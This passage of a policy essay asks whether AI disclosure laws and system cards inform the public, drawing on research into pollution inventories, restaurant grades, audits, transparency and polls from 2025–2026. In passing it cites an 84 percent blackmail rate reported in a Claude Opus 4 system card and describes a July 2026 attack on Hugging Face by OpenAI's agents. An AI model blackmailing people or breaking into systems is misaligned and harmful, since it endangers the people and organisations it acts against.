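| Moderately effective | Nutrition labels; toxic pollution; workplace chemicals |
| Ineffective | Hospital safety; advance notice of factory closures |

A rating of "highly effective" means that most users and disclosers changed their behaviour as lawmakers wanted, which can happen without the public learning much. The mortgage rules, for instance, required banks to report their lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Campaigners used the figures to pressure banks, and regulators consulted the figures before approving mergers. Lending to minorities improved, although most borrowers had presumably never seen the data.

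In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, Mary Graham warned that transparency was "not a quick fix". She wrote the essay in response to seven AI companies' promises of greater openness to President Biden in July 2023. Congress's first rules on company finances left out banks and railroads and did not standardise the reports. The disclosures became useful over decades, as investors, accountants and auditors came to depend on them and successive scandals led to stricter rules. Graham recommended that AI regulators monitor their disclosure rules constantly, update them often and enforce them.

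In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) list conditions under which governments should look for a tool other than disclosure. These include having no agreed way to measure a risk and no clear way to communicate it. Both apply to the risk of an AI catastrophe, so their framework is less encouraging for AI disclosure than their reputation as defenders of disclosure suggests.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) applied this literature to laws that make developers describe their training data. Shen, Liu and colleagues expect full disclosures to overwhelm ordinary consumers, and would prefer rules designed for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain the disclosures to them. They also doubt that consumers can put much pressure on developers, because most developers train their models on as much of the internet as possible, leaving dissatisfied customers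 without a better alternative.

Even nutrition labels, a popular model for AI disclosure, are less reliable than they look. Shen and colleagues note that in 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that labels on 48 percent of randomly sampled products misstated the vitamin A and C content. More recently, a rule on sesame allergens led companies to list sesame in more foods, since they risked little by over-reporting it. The company cyberattack warnings described earlier became less informative in much the same way.

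### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Two years later Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which American manufacturers must report how many pounds of each listed chemical every factory releases in a year. No national record of these emissions had existed before.

Releases fell by about 43 percent in the first eleven years, according to the Environmental Protection Agency. Some companies promised drastic cuts almost a year before the first figures came out, so they were reacting to the prospect of bad publicity rather than to anything the public had done. The true improvement was probably smaller than reported. According to Fung and colleagues, some factories changed only how they estimated emissions, and others may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were more toxic.

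Investors and journalists paid attention when the agency released the first figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that newspapers were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. It also found that the share prices of companies in the database fell by more than market movements could explain, with the average company losing $4.1 million in value on the day of the release. Share prices should move only when investors learn something unexpected, so the fall is good evidence that they learned something from the data.

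Residents learned almost nothing from the Toxics Release Inventory. Atlas (2007), in *TRI to Communicate*, surveyed 1,292 people in two counties, and very few recalled the inventory unprompted or recognised it when an interviewer mentioned it. Some could still have read about a polluting factory in the newspaper without knowing the source of the figures, but when Atlas asked people to name local facilities that used hazardous chemicals, only a minuscule share named any that were in the inventory. Hardly anyone had acted on the data.

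The evidence from house prices is more mixed. If buyers knew which factories released the most, homes nearby should have become cheaper when the data came out. One study that Fung and colleagues cite found no such effect. The economist Nicholas Sanders studied a later expansion of the inventory and found that households revised their beliefs about local pollution. But he inferred those beliefs from house prices, which a few well-informed buyers can change without their neighbours knowing why.

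The coverage that reached people could also mislead them. Reporters treated pounds of chemicals as a measure of danger and published lists of the "worst polluters". A factory that released 1,000 pounds of a mild irritant would rank above one that released ten pounds of a potent carcinogen. Fung and colleagues believe such headlines encouraged managers to reduce the total weight of their emissions instead of the risk to health. The 84 percent blackmail rate in the Claude Opus 4 system card is similarly easy to report but hard to interpret.

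In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) studied 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 and found that their emissions got more press coverage where more newspapers operated nearby. In her model, companies cut emissions in advance because they fear being named. That fear can reduce emissions even if no story runs, but then readers have no coverage to learn from.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Since the late 1990s, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, usually A, B or C, in the window. Supporters of disclosure have relied heavily on this case because the grade is simple and people see it when deciding whether to go in.

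The evidence came from a 2003 study by the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie. They compared revenue, inspection scores and hospital admissions before and after the county introduced the grades. Revenue rose by about 6 percent at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. Inspection scores improved, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Fung and colleagues rated the system highly effective largely because of these results.

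The hospital result has not held up. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it, using more years of hospital data and adding records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

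This challenge doesn't affect the revenue figures, so diners may still have responded to the grades. The rise in inspection scores is harder to interpret because inspectors knew that a point or two could decide whether a restaurant kept its A, and some may have scored more generously.

Neither study measured what diners knew. People who avoided restaurants with a C had probably learned from the letter that the kitchen was dirtier, but few would have known what the inspector found or how much more likely the restaurant was to make them ill. If Ho and his colleagues are right that the grades had no visible effect on illness, diners who felt safer at restaurants with an A may have been slightly misled.

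### Municipal audits in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It published the findings and sent them to the media. The lottery created something close to an experiment, which the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan analysed in 2008.

"Exposing Corrupt Politicians" looked at Brazilian mayors who were eligible for re-election in October 2004. The audit came out before the vote in some towns and after it in others. Comparing towns with the same number of corrupt violations separated the effect of publishing the findings from the effect of the corruption itself, which voters might have noticed anyway.

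Publishing an audit before the election reduced a mayor's chance of winning by about 7 percentage points, or roughly a sixth, when auditors had found two violations. In towns with a local radio station, the reduction was about 11 points. Mayors with clean audits also did better where a station could broadcast the news. Few voters would have read an auditor's report, but a radio presenter could tell them in a sentence that the mayor had stolen the money for school meals.

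Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that a disclosure taught the public something, but it is indirect. Ferraz and Finan counted votes and did not test voters' knowledge. In a close race, very few people need to hear the news to change the result. If one voter in fifty switches from the mayor to the main challenger, the gap between them moves by four percentage points. Campaigners and local politicians may also have read the audits and abandoned the mayor, taking votes with them.

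The audits also changed how mayors behaved. In a later study with Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan found about 8 percent less corruption in towns that had already been audited. They attributed most of this reduction to officials' fear of prosecution and other penalties, and a smaller part to fear of losing an election.

Publishing information on public services has produced less consistent results elsewhere. Kosack and Fung (2014), in *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, reviewed 16 experiments in developing countries. Some were very successful, while others had little effect. Schnell (2023), in *To know is to act?*, found that citizens react to news of corruption, especially if it spreads widely, the subject already matters to them and they expect somebody to be punished. Brazil's audits met those conditions unusually well.

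### Who paid for the campaign

Campaign finance laws require political groups to reveal their donors, partly so that voters can judge the groups' motives. The political scientist David Primo tested that argument in an experiment on a ballot issue, published in 2013. The experiment measured participants' knowledge directly, unlike the main studies of restaurants and audits.

Participants could look at campaign material and news before deciding how to vote. For some, the news included articles with the kind of donor information that disclosure laws produce. Primo then tested whether participants knew which side various interest groups were on, and found that access to the disclosure information made almost no difference.

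His explanation is that disclosure matters only if it adds to what people would otherwise know. Voters in a ballot campaign already see advertisements, endorsements and news, so a list of donors may be redundant. The same objection applies to AI laws that require companies to publish cards they were already publishing.

The result is limited because it comes from an experiment on a single issue, where other information was close at hand. Disclosure should be more useful when a wealthy donor hides behind a group with a pleasant name and nobody else has exposed the connection. Primo's research began as a report for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that challenges campaign finance rules in court, which is a reason to check the study's design but not to dismiss its findings.

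Knowing who is behind a campaign can help voters. Arthur Lupia, the critic of knowledge tests mentioned earlier, questioned Los Angeles voters in 1988 about five competing proposals on car insurance. Voters who knew little about the proposals but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like the best-informed voters. Primo's study suggests, however, that voters may not learn this kind of information from a disclosure law.

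Primo's experiment could not show how donors behave. Fung and colleagues point out that a candidate often cannot tell whether voters disliked the source of the money or something else, so even annoyed voters may send no clear signal. They also noted in 2004 that the public generally could not get campaign finance information in real time, which is a serious defect when voters must decide by election day.

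### How a system card compares

A system card is unlike the disclosures that seem to have reached the public:

| Disclosure | Form | When people get it | Choice open to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grade | One letter | At the door | Eat somewhere else |
| Brazilian audit | Official report, often summarised on radio | Before an election, in some towns | Vote against the mayor |
| Campaign finance report | List of donors and amounts | Before a vote, if the filing is prompt | Vote yes or no |
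| Toxics inventory | Pounds of each chemical, by factory | Once a year | Move house or campaign |
| System card | Often more than 200 pages | When a company releases a model | Switch chatbots or campaign |

Length is the easiest problem to fix. A government could turn each card into a grade, and the experiment with simulated AI systems described earlier suggests that people can use simple labels well. But hygiene inspectors have an agreed checklist, and AI safety researchers have no equivalent. A single grade would also hide the difference between a model that invents facts and one that could help somebody make a weapon.

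Timing is a smaller obstacle. A card appears on the day a model is released, which is good timing for anyone choosing a model that week. But most people use whatever model their employer bought or their phone came with, and the company may replace it a few months later without their noticing.

The lack of choice matters most. Someone who dislikes what a card reports about invented facts can use another company's chatbot. Switching does not protect her from a stranger who uses the first company's model to attack a power grid, the kind of risk the American state laws cover. In this respect she is like someone who lives downwind of a factory. Kosack and Fung observe that people who cannot leave a provider must put pressure on it directly or go through politicians. Both take more effort than avoiding a restaurant, and a busy person has little reason to study a danger she can't do much about.

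The toxics inventory is therefore the closest match of the four, which suggests that system cards could make companies more careful while most people remain unaware of the cards. Investors might sell their shares, reporters might embarrass a company, and legislators might use the cards to write stricter rules. The effect on share prices would be weaker for developers not listed on a stock exchange.

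Business customers may be the most promising readers of AI disclosures. Since the 1980s, American manufacturers have had to send safety sheets with the hazardous chemicals they sell, and employers must show the sheets to their workers. According to Fung and colleagues, workers understood only about 60 percent of the information and rarely used it to change how they worked. But in one survey, 30 percent of employers said they had switched to safer chemicals in response. A hospital or bank that builds services on an AI model is in a similar position to those employers, because it has staff who can read a technical document, a contract to negotiate, and lawyers who will ask what the developer disclosed if something goes wrong.

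## Transparent institutions and political knowledge across countries

Each of those laws required the disclosure of particular facts. Political scientists have also studied something broader, institutional transparency, or how far the public can see what a governing institution does and why. If people under open governments know more about politics, disclosure might inform the public slowly, through years of contact with open institutions, even when hardly anyone remembers a single document.

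The main evidence for this idea comes from *Explaining Political Knowledge*, an article by the political scientist Nicholas Clark in *Political Studies*. Clark compared 40 countries and found that people knew more about politics where governments were rated more transparent and accountable. The difference was small and has several possible causes, so it offers supporters of AI disclosure only limited evidence that openness educates people.

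### What Clark measured

Clark used surveys from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, conducted after national elections in 40 countries between 2006 and 2011. He describes all 40 countries as democracies, although one of them, Belarus, was authoritarian.

His first measure of knowledge was how accurately people could place political parties on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). For each of a country's three largest parties, Clark took the distance between a person's answer and the average answer in that country. He then averaged the three distances and added a minus sign, so that a higher score means greater accuracy:

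score = −(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) / 3

Suppose people in one country place the three parties at 3, 5 and 8 on average. A voter who places them at 2, 5 and 10 is off by 1, 0 and 2 points, so her score is −1. The average score in Clark's data was −1.68.

This measure counts the average citizen's answer as correct, so a person who is right when most people are wrong loses points. Somebody who knows nothing about the parties in this example could also do fairly well, since answering 5 for all of them would score −1.67, almost exactly the average in Clark's data.

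Clark's other measure was a quiz of three factual questions, which most of the national surveys included. Many of the questions were about what position a well-known person held or how many members a legislature had. *Assessing the Stability of Gender Gaps Cross-Nationally* (2020) found that party placement and factual recall are distinct kinds of knowledge that researchers cannot substitute for each other, so it helps that Clark tested both.

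The quiz questions differed from country to country, which makes the national scores hard to compare. France came in the top five, but its survey used true-or-false questions, where guessing gets about half the answers right. Japan came near the bottom with Thailand and Peru, which may be due more to its questions than to what its voters knew. Clark got similar results after excluding the eight countries that used true-or-false questions, but this doesn't account for differences in difficulty among the remaining countries. Fortin-Rittberger (2016), in *Cross-National Gender Gaps in Political Knowledge*, examined 106 surveys from the same project and found that the format and difficulty of the questions affected the gap between men's and women's scores more than political institutions did.

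Clark measured how open each government was using the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine opinion surveys and expert assessments into ratings from −2.5 to 2.5. He considered the "voice and accountability" rating the most relevant. In his account, it covers transparency (whether people can find out what officials do), openness (whether they can engage with officials) and responsiveness (whether officials react). Belarus had the lowest rating in his sample, at −1.59, and Norway the highest, at 1.56. He also tried the ratings for political stability, the rule of law and control of corruption, because corrupt or unstable governments are less likely to let people see what they do.

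Clark tested three hypotheses:

1. People know more about politics where government is more transparent, open and responsive. For example, someone who goes to a council meeting to complain about a zoning law may have to sit through the rest of the agenda, and will learn how the council works.
2. Education makes less difference to knowledge in such countries, because people with little schooling get more chances to watch politics and practise making sense of it.
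3. Openness and political efficacy, the belief that one can influence politics, reinforce each other. People who expect officials to listen have more reason to stay informed.

### The model and its results

People in one country share a government, a school system and a press. A study that treated a thousand Norwegians as a thousand separate tests of Norway's institutions would therefore be far too confident in its results. Clark dealt with this by using a multilevel model, which separates differences between countries from differences between people within a country. In simplified form:

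knowledge = country level + b × education + other personal traits + individual variation

country level = a₀ + a₁ × governance rating + other national conditions + unexplained difference

The personal traits include income, age, sex, party attachment and political efficacy. The national conditions include the number of parties, the electoral rules and the age of the political regime. The coefficient a₁ measures whether people know more in countries with better ratings, holding the rest of the model constant. Clark let b vary with the rating to test whether education matters less in open countries.

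The results supported his main hypothesis. People in countries with higher ratings for voice and accountability placed parties more accurately and answered more factual questions correctly. The model predicts a placement score of −2.83 at Belarus's rating and −1.55 at Norway's, an improvement of 1.28 points on the left-right scale. But Belarus is an extreme case. Between Taiwan's rating of 0.70 and Norway's, the predicted score improves by only 0.35 points, about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary).

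Clark also reported how much of the variation in knowledge lies between countries, and how much of that part the rating explains. Multiplying the two figures gives the rating's share of all the variation:

| Measure | Variation that lies between countries | Part of that explained by the rating | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party placement | 14% | 7% | 0.14 × 0.07 ≈ 1% |
| Factual questions | 12% | 17% | 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 2% |

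These products are approximate. They may also overstate transparency's contribution, because the models behind the 7 and 17 percent figures added the number of parties and other national conditions along with the rating, and those may account for part of each figure.

About 98 or 99 percent of the variation is therefore unrelated to the rating, and most of it is among people who live under the same government. Knowing how transparent a stranger's government was would barely help someone guess the stranger's quiz score. The association could still matter for policy, since a government can publish more but cannot change its citizens' ages, and a small gain for each adult adds up across a country.

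Clark expected transparency to narrow the gap in party placement between more and less educated people, but the gap was wider where governments were more transparent. The difference in accuracy between people with a college education and people with only primary schooling was about 0.22 points greater at Norway's transparency rating than at Belarus's. That is much less than the overall improvement of 1.28 points, so people with little schooling probably gained from transparency too, but less. Clark concluded that transparency may give people access to information without making them better at interpreting it. Studies of news coverage have found a similar knowledge gap.

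The belief that one can influence politics slightly changed the relationship between openness and party placement, but had no detectable effect on the one between openness and factual knowledge.

### Parties, elections and a free press

Earlier researchers had studied electoral systems, rather than transparency, as a cause of political knowledge. In 1997 Gordon and Segura argued that voters learn more in countries with many parties, because each party has to set itself apart, and in countries with competitive elections, because voters have more reason to pay attention. Clark's data did not support this. Voters placed parties less accurately in countries with more of them, perhaps because they found it hard to keep track of them all, and the electoral rules made little consistent difference.

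Berggren (2001), in *Institutional Context and Reduction of the Resource Bias in Political Sophistication*, found that people with more money or schooling had a smaller advantage in party and electoral systems that produce a lot of free information. This seems to conflict with Clark's finding on education, but the two may describe different kinds of information. Parties that want votes take their message to people who never asked for it, in words they can follow, whereas a ministry that publishes its minutes mostly helps people who already read such documents. An AI company that posts a system card on its website is likewise publishing information that people have to seek out.

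A free press may also account for part of Clark's result. Schoonvelde, in *Countries with less Government interference in the media*, compared 22 countries and found that voters knew more, as he too measured it by party placement, where governments interfered less with the media. Leeson (2008), in *Media Freedom, Political Knowledge, and Participation*, found that people in central and eastern Europe knew less about politics where the state controlled more of the media. Countries with a free press also tend to have transparent governments, so Clark's rating could reflect the work of journalists. His model did not include a measure of the media, and he named the information environment as the most obvious subject for future research.

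Political stability may also matter. According to *Political Knowledge in the Context of Changing Institutions* (2024), which used data from Latin America, Africa and the countries in Clark's survey project, people have fewer chances and less reason to learn about politics where parties and institutions keep changing. The same problem could limit public knowledge of AI, because AI companies replace their models much more often than parties change in most countries.

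### Following change within countries

Norway and Belarus differ in so many ways that comparing them can reveal little about transparency alone. Studies within a single country avoid much of this problem.

The closest test of transparency comes from American state legislatures. Since the mid-twentieth century, many states have passed laws requiring their legislatures to meet in public. *Attitudinal Consequences*, a chapter of Kirkland and Harden's (2022) book on these laws, compares survey answers from states with open and closed meetings. People in states with open meetings were more likely to answer "don't know" to a factual question about their legislature, and those who did answer were less likely to be right.

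The University of Notre Dame's *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups, not citizenry* describes surveys from 2012 to 2020 that asked people which party controlled the lower chamber, an easy question by the standards of AI policy. Open meetings seem to have helped lobbyists rather than citizens. More interest groups registered to lobby in states with open meetings, and they gave more money to sitting politicians.

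Open-meetings laws probably did not reduce public knowledge, because the comparison is between states rather than before and after a law, and the states that adopted these laws may already have differed from the others. But everyone compared lived in one country with the same national press and constitution, which removes several rival explanations for Clark's result. If transparency alone did much to educate the public, the states with these laws should have scored at least slightly higher than the others.

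Open meetings were associated with higher approval of the legislature among people who supported the party in charge. In *Seeing the State*, however, Bauhr, Grimes and Harring (2010) found that in more corrupt countries, greater transparency was associated with lower trust in political institutions but more civic activity. They also describe experiments in Sweden and the Netherlands in which people who read more about how officials had reached a decision trusted those officials less. Disclosure can evidently make people view an institution more or less favorably, but neither change shows that they have learned anything.

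People seem to learn more about politics when they can vote on an issue than when they can only observe. *Are Voters Better Informed When They Have a Larger Say in Politics?* (Benz and Stutzer, 2002) examined a 1996 survey in which about 65,000 people in 15 countries answered ten questions about the European Union, such as how many members it had. People in the six countries that had recently held a referendum on Europe got 3.82 answers right on average, compared with 3.21 elsewhere. After adjusting for education, income and other traits, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, but the difference for the countries that had voted most recently still was. France and Ireland had voted in 1992, and by 1996 their citizens knew no more than people in countries without a referendum.

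Benz and Stutzer also followed countries over time, using eight surveys from 1992 to 1997. After seven of the eight referendums, people felt better informed about the European Union than the general trend would predict. Two problems weaken this evidence. First, the surveys did not cover Austria, Norway or Sweden until after those countries had voted, so their results compare the months after the vote with later years. The two largest effects came from these three countries. Second, respondents rated their own knowledge, and self-rated knowledge of AI has shown almost no relation to test scores.

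Switzerland provides a better comparison because its 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a public vote. Benz and Stutzer rated each canton from 1 (hardest) to 6 (easiest), based on barriers such as the number of signatures required. They counted how many of three questions about national politics each person answered correctly. Each additional point on the scale made a person about 2 percentage points more likely to answer one more question correctly. The gap between Geneva, at 1.75, and Basel-Landschaft, at 5.69, corresponds to 7 to 8 percentage points. One of the questions asked how many signatures a national initiative needs, which may favour people who live where initiatives are common.

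Benz and Stutzer explain these results by the supply of political information and the demand for it. Politicians who might lose a referendum have to explain their case, so more information reaches people. Voters also want more of it, so that they aren't left out or made to look foolish when friends and colleagues argue about the issue. For example, Danish politicians had to explain the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, to the public far more than German politicians did, because Danes voted on the treaty and Germans did not.

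Institutions can also teach people by attracting attention. Venturini (2024) studied 12 European countries between 1992 and 2018, six of which introduced legal quotas for women candidates. Women's predicted chance of answering a political question correctly was about 45 percent without quotas and 50 percent with them, while men's hardly differed. Among people aged 15 to 31, the gap between men and women was more than 30 percent smaller with quotas, and the effect lasted for at least six years. Quotas disclose no information themselves, but Venturini argues that the debates over them made women pay more attention to politics. However, countries that chose quotas may have been changing in other ways too.

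Some of these effects may take decades to appear. *Gender, Political Knowledge and Descriptive Representation* (Dassonneville and McAllister, 2018) linked a woman's political knowledge to how many women held office when she reached voting age. If openness works similarly, surveys taken a year or two after an AI law could miss most of its effect.

### Central banks

Central banks resemble AI companies more closely than legislatures do. They employ specialists, publish long technical documents and make decisions that affect everybody but that the public doesn't vote on. They were once secretive, but over the past few decades most have begun to publish their targets and forecasts and explain their interest rate decisions.

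This openness has not produced a well-informed public. In a survey of Dutch households, van der Cruijsen, Jansen and de Haan (2015) found that people's knowledge of the European Central Bank's objectives was "far from perfect". Publishing more documents would not remove the two obstacles they identified, which were that many people had little desire to be informed and many did not realise how little they knew.

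People who made more use of information about the bank understood it better, and those who knew its objectives were better able to form inflation expectations. Van der Cruijsen and colleagues take this as a sign that communication could improve public knowledge. It could, but people who already understand monetary policy are also more likely to read about it, so we can't tell from the survey how much they learned by reading.

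People also have a stronger personal reason to follow a central bank than an AI company's safety tests, because interest rates affect their mortgages and savings. If their knowledge of central banks is still patchy, they will probably know no more about a system card's chapter on biological weapons.

### From governments to AI companies

Somebody who wanted to use Clark's study in support of the AI laws would have to argue roughly as follows:

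1. People know more about politics where government is more transparent.
2. Transparency causes at least part of the difference.
3. Transparency works in the same way for AI companies as it does for governments.
4. The new laws make AI companies substantially more transparent to the public.

Therefore the laws will raise what the public knows about AI risk.

Clark's data support the opening claim, within the limits of his two measures. The claim about the new laws is doubtful regardless of his study, since the leading developers already published system cards and the states keep incident reports confidential. Even if the laws changed a good deal, the benefit might be small. The difference between Taiwan's rating and Norway's, which reflects how an entire state treats its citizens, goes with a gain of a third of a standard deviation. A rule about what a few companies must post on their websites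 is a much smaller change. Four objections bear on the two remaining claims, that transparency causes the difference and that companies resemble governments in this respect.

**The data are correlational.** Clark observed each country once, so he could not see whether knowledge rose after a government became more open. The influence could run the other way, because well-informed voters may demand open government and punish politicians who refuse it. Something else could also produce both openness and knowledge. Clark adjusted for each person's income and education but not for national wealth, and he suggested that later studies look at economic development.

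Researchers cannot assign constitutions to countries at random, but studies with better designs, of Swiss cantons and European referendums, also find that institutions affect knowledge. These studies give good reason to believe that institutions matter, though they concern the right to vote on an issue rather than transparency. The American study of open meetings isolates transparency much better, and it found no gain in knowledge.

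A country can earn a high rating for voice and accountability because its officials publish documents, because they listen to complaints, or because its people can speak freely. Clark's results do not show which of these teaches people about politics. The rating for the rule of law explained 14 percent of the differences between countries in party placement, twice as much as voice and accountability did. The rule of law is even further from what most people mean by transparency, so good government in general may account for much of the link between these ratings and political knowledge.

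Clark would presumably answer that the parts of the rating depend on one another. People have little reason to read the minutes of a council that ignores them, so transparency may teach them something only when officials also respond. That is a sensible defence of using a broad rating to compare countries. But if it is right, it weakens the argument for AI disclosure, because the state laws require companies to publish information but not to respond to the public.

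Findings about government transparency may not apply to AI companies. Children learn about government at school, adults pay taxes to it, and elections bring politics into the news whether people want it or not. People get no such steady instruction about AI companies. "Transparency" also covers very different reforms, which Kosack and Fung sort into four types, so success with one type is weak evidence about another. Clark tested whether people knew about parties and officials. The nearest equivalent for AI would be knowing which companies build the most capable models and who runs them, and someone could know all of that without knowing what the companies' safety tests found.

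There are two decent replies. First, frontier developers are unlike most companies because their decisions can affect people who never bought anything from them. In that respect they resemble governing institutions, though the central bank evidence suggests that this resemblance will do little for public knowledge. Second, customers may have more reason to learn than voters do. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, an essay on political ignorance, argues that people have a much stronger incentive to learn about places they might move to than about candidates, because each person decides alone where to live, while a single vote hardly ever changes an election. Choosing a chatbot is also an individual decision, but switching chatbots does not let customers escape the catastrophic risks in the state laws, so the second reply fails for those risks.

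**Citizens cannot take part in an AI lab's decisions.** This is the most damaging objection, because taking part seems to be what makes people learn. Danes studied the Maastricht Treaty because they had to vote on it and because politicians needed to persuade them. No company has to win a public vote before it releases a model, so it has no similar reason to explain the risks to people who will never read a system card. Those people also have no deadline for forming an opinion.

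A personal stake in information can sometimes take the place of a vote. Bauhr and colleagues retell a newspaper's account of Chanchala Devi, a poor woman in India who had waited four years for a housing grant while her richer neighbours received theirs. Local activists helped her use a new right-to-information law to ask how officials had decided the other applications, and she got the money within days. She had a strong reason to seek the information and could use it at once. The American AI laws give the public no comparable right to question a developer.

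The best reply is that people can take part in the politics of AI even though they have no say inside a laboratory. They elect the legislators who write these laws, and Californians can also put a proposed law to a statewide vote. A ballot measure on AI safety would give both sides a reason to search the system cards for anything that helped their case and repeat it to millions of people. Disclosure would then matter a great deal because it would supply the facts for the argument. But the experience of France and Ireland suggests that within four years voters could forget much of what they had learned.

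## What surveys show before and after the disclosures of 2026

The evidence so far has come from older laws, other institutions and experiments. Polls could test the argument for disclosure more directly, because American pollsters asked about AI many times in 2025 and 2026. If the new disclosures taught the public anything, people should have known more after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, or after Anthropic published the Claude Mythos Preview card in April, than before. OpenAI announced July's attack on Hugging Face voluntarily, so anything people learned from that announcement is evidence for openness but not for the law.

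A before-and-after comparison needs pollsters to repeat their questions, and few did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 1,330 adults in late winter and 1,320 in early summer, including 1,241 who took part both times. It published both sets of answers in *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll also returned to the subject in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as did Rutgers in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Anthropic questioned 51,993 Americans just before SB 53 took effect and plans to repeat the survey regularly. Its baseline is unusually large, but the company has an interest in the results.

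| Date | Event | Survey waves |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | | Rutgers |
| April 2025 | | Quinnipiac |
| November–December 2025 | | Anthropic |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| February–March 2026 | | Annenberg; Quinnipiac |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic publishes the Mythos Preview card | |
| June–early August 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (July) | Annenberg (16 June–19 July); Rutgers (5 July–1 August) |
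| September 2026 | An Anthropic researcher resigns over safety; the company's chief executive calls for a slowdown | Quinnipiac |

Annenberg finished interviewing only 11 days after OpenAI began the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Its two survey waves can therefore show changes after the Mythos card, but almost nothing about the effect of the attack.

### Awareness

Americans were hearing more about AI well before the law took effect. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) found that nearly half had heard "a lot" or "a great deal" about it by August 2025, up from just over a third a year earlier. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half had heard a lot by February 2026, up from 26 percent in 2022. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a much more likely cause of that increase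 than a law that had been in force for seven weeks.

Annenberg found no further rise after the Mythos card. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78 percent in February and March and 76 percent in June and July. That fall is within the margin of error, and a drop in AI use would account for it. The share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent, and these people hear much less about it. If use had stayed at its winter level, with users and non-users each as aware as they were in the summer, the summer figure would also have been about 78 percent.

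The question was a poor way to detect the effect of a system card. Most people who read about Mythos in April had presumably already heard a lot about AI, so they would have given the same answer in both waves.

Questions about particular companies are more revealing. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March survey of 2,187 registered voters, of whom 74 percent said they had heard of OpenAI, 47 percent of Anthropic and 15 percent of xAI. Only 1.8 percent said they had heard of Moros, a company the researchers had invented, so bluffing cannot explain much of the recognition of the real companies. Most voters had therefore never heard of Anthropic about three weeks before it published the Mythos card.

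Voters with a postgraduate degree were 26 percentage points more likely to know of Anthropic than voters who had not gone beyond high school. For Apple, the gap was 3.6 points.

In June, 51 percent of adults recognised "Claude (Anthropic)" in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). The extra four points can't be credited to the card, because Verasight sampled all adults rather than registered voters and named Anthropic's chatbot as well as the company.

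A few pollsters asked about specific events. In a September poll by Reuters and the research firm Ipsos, 69 percent of people said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The poll did not test what they remembered. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes a June poll that asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a new model, which the two were disputing at the time. The most common answer, from 56 percent, was that they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

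Those two results are consistent if people notice the general theme of AI news but miss the particular stories. But Verasight didn't let people answer that they trusted neither side, so some who felt that way may have chosen the second answer.

Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) shows how hard it is to measure awareness of an incident. In May the firm told people that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, then asked how they felt about it. Thirteen percent said they had not heard about it. Others may have learned of it from the question and expressed their disgust, so the share who had not heard about it before the poll could be much higher.

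### Concern

Pollsters have asked far more about worry than about anything else. The table shows the questions that allow some comparison over time.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025; 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative (Annenberg) | 42% in February–March 2026 | 39% in June–July 2026 |
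| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | Nearly 40% in 2026 |

The largest change in Quinnipiac University Poll's figures, a rise of 11 points, came before the Mythos card and the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 took effect during that period but had been in force for only about three months when the period ended. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a similar rise over a year in Gallup's figures. Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes had been improving for two years before that. AI was spreading through workplaces and schools as these figures rose, and people may simply have disliked what they saw.

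Expectations of harm hardly changed in Quinnipiac's polls from March to September, despite a model too dangerous for general release, a mass break-in by AI agents and public warnings from inside the industry. Reuters described the 39 percent in its own poll as a new high, but the three-point rise since August could be chance. Each Reuters poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin on the change between two polls is about 4.

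Fear of an AI catastrophe was widespread by September. A Quinnipiac poll found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll described in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. Most people also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

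The Hugging Face attack may not explain these answers, because other events also preceded the poll. Landymore reports that an Anthropic researcher quit that month, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on American AI companies to slow down together. A poll taken in mid-September cannot separate the effects of these warnings from the effect of the July attack.

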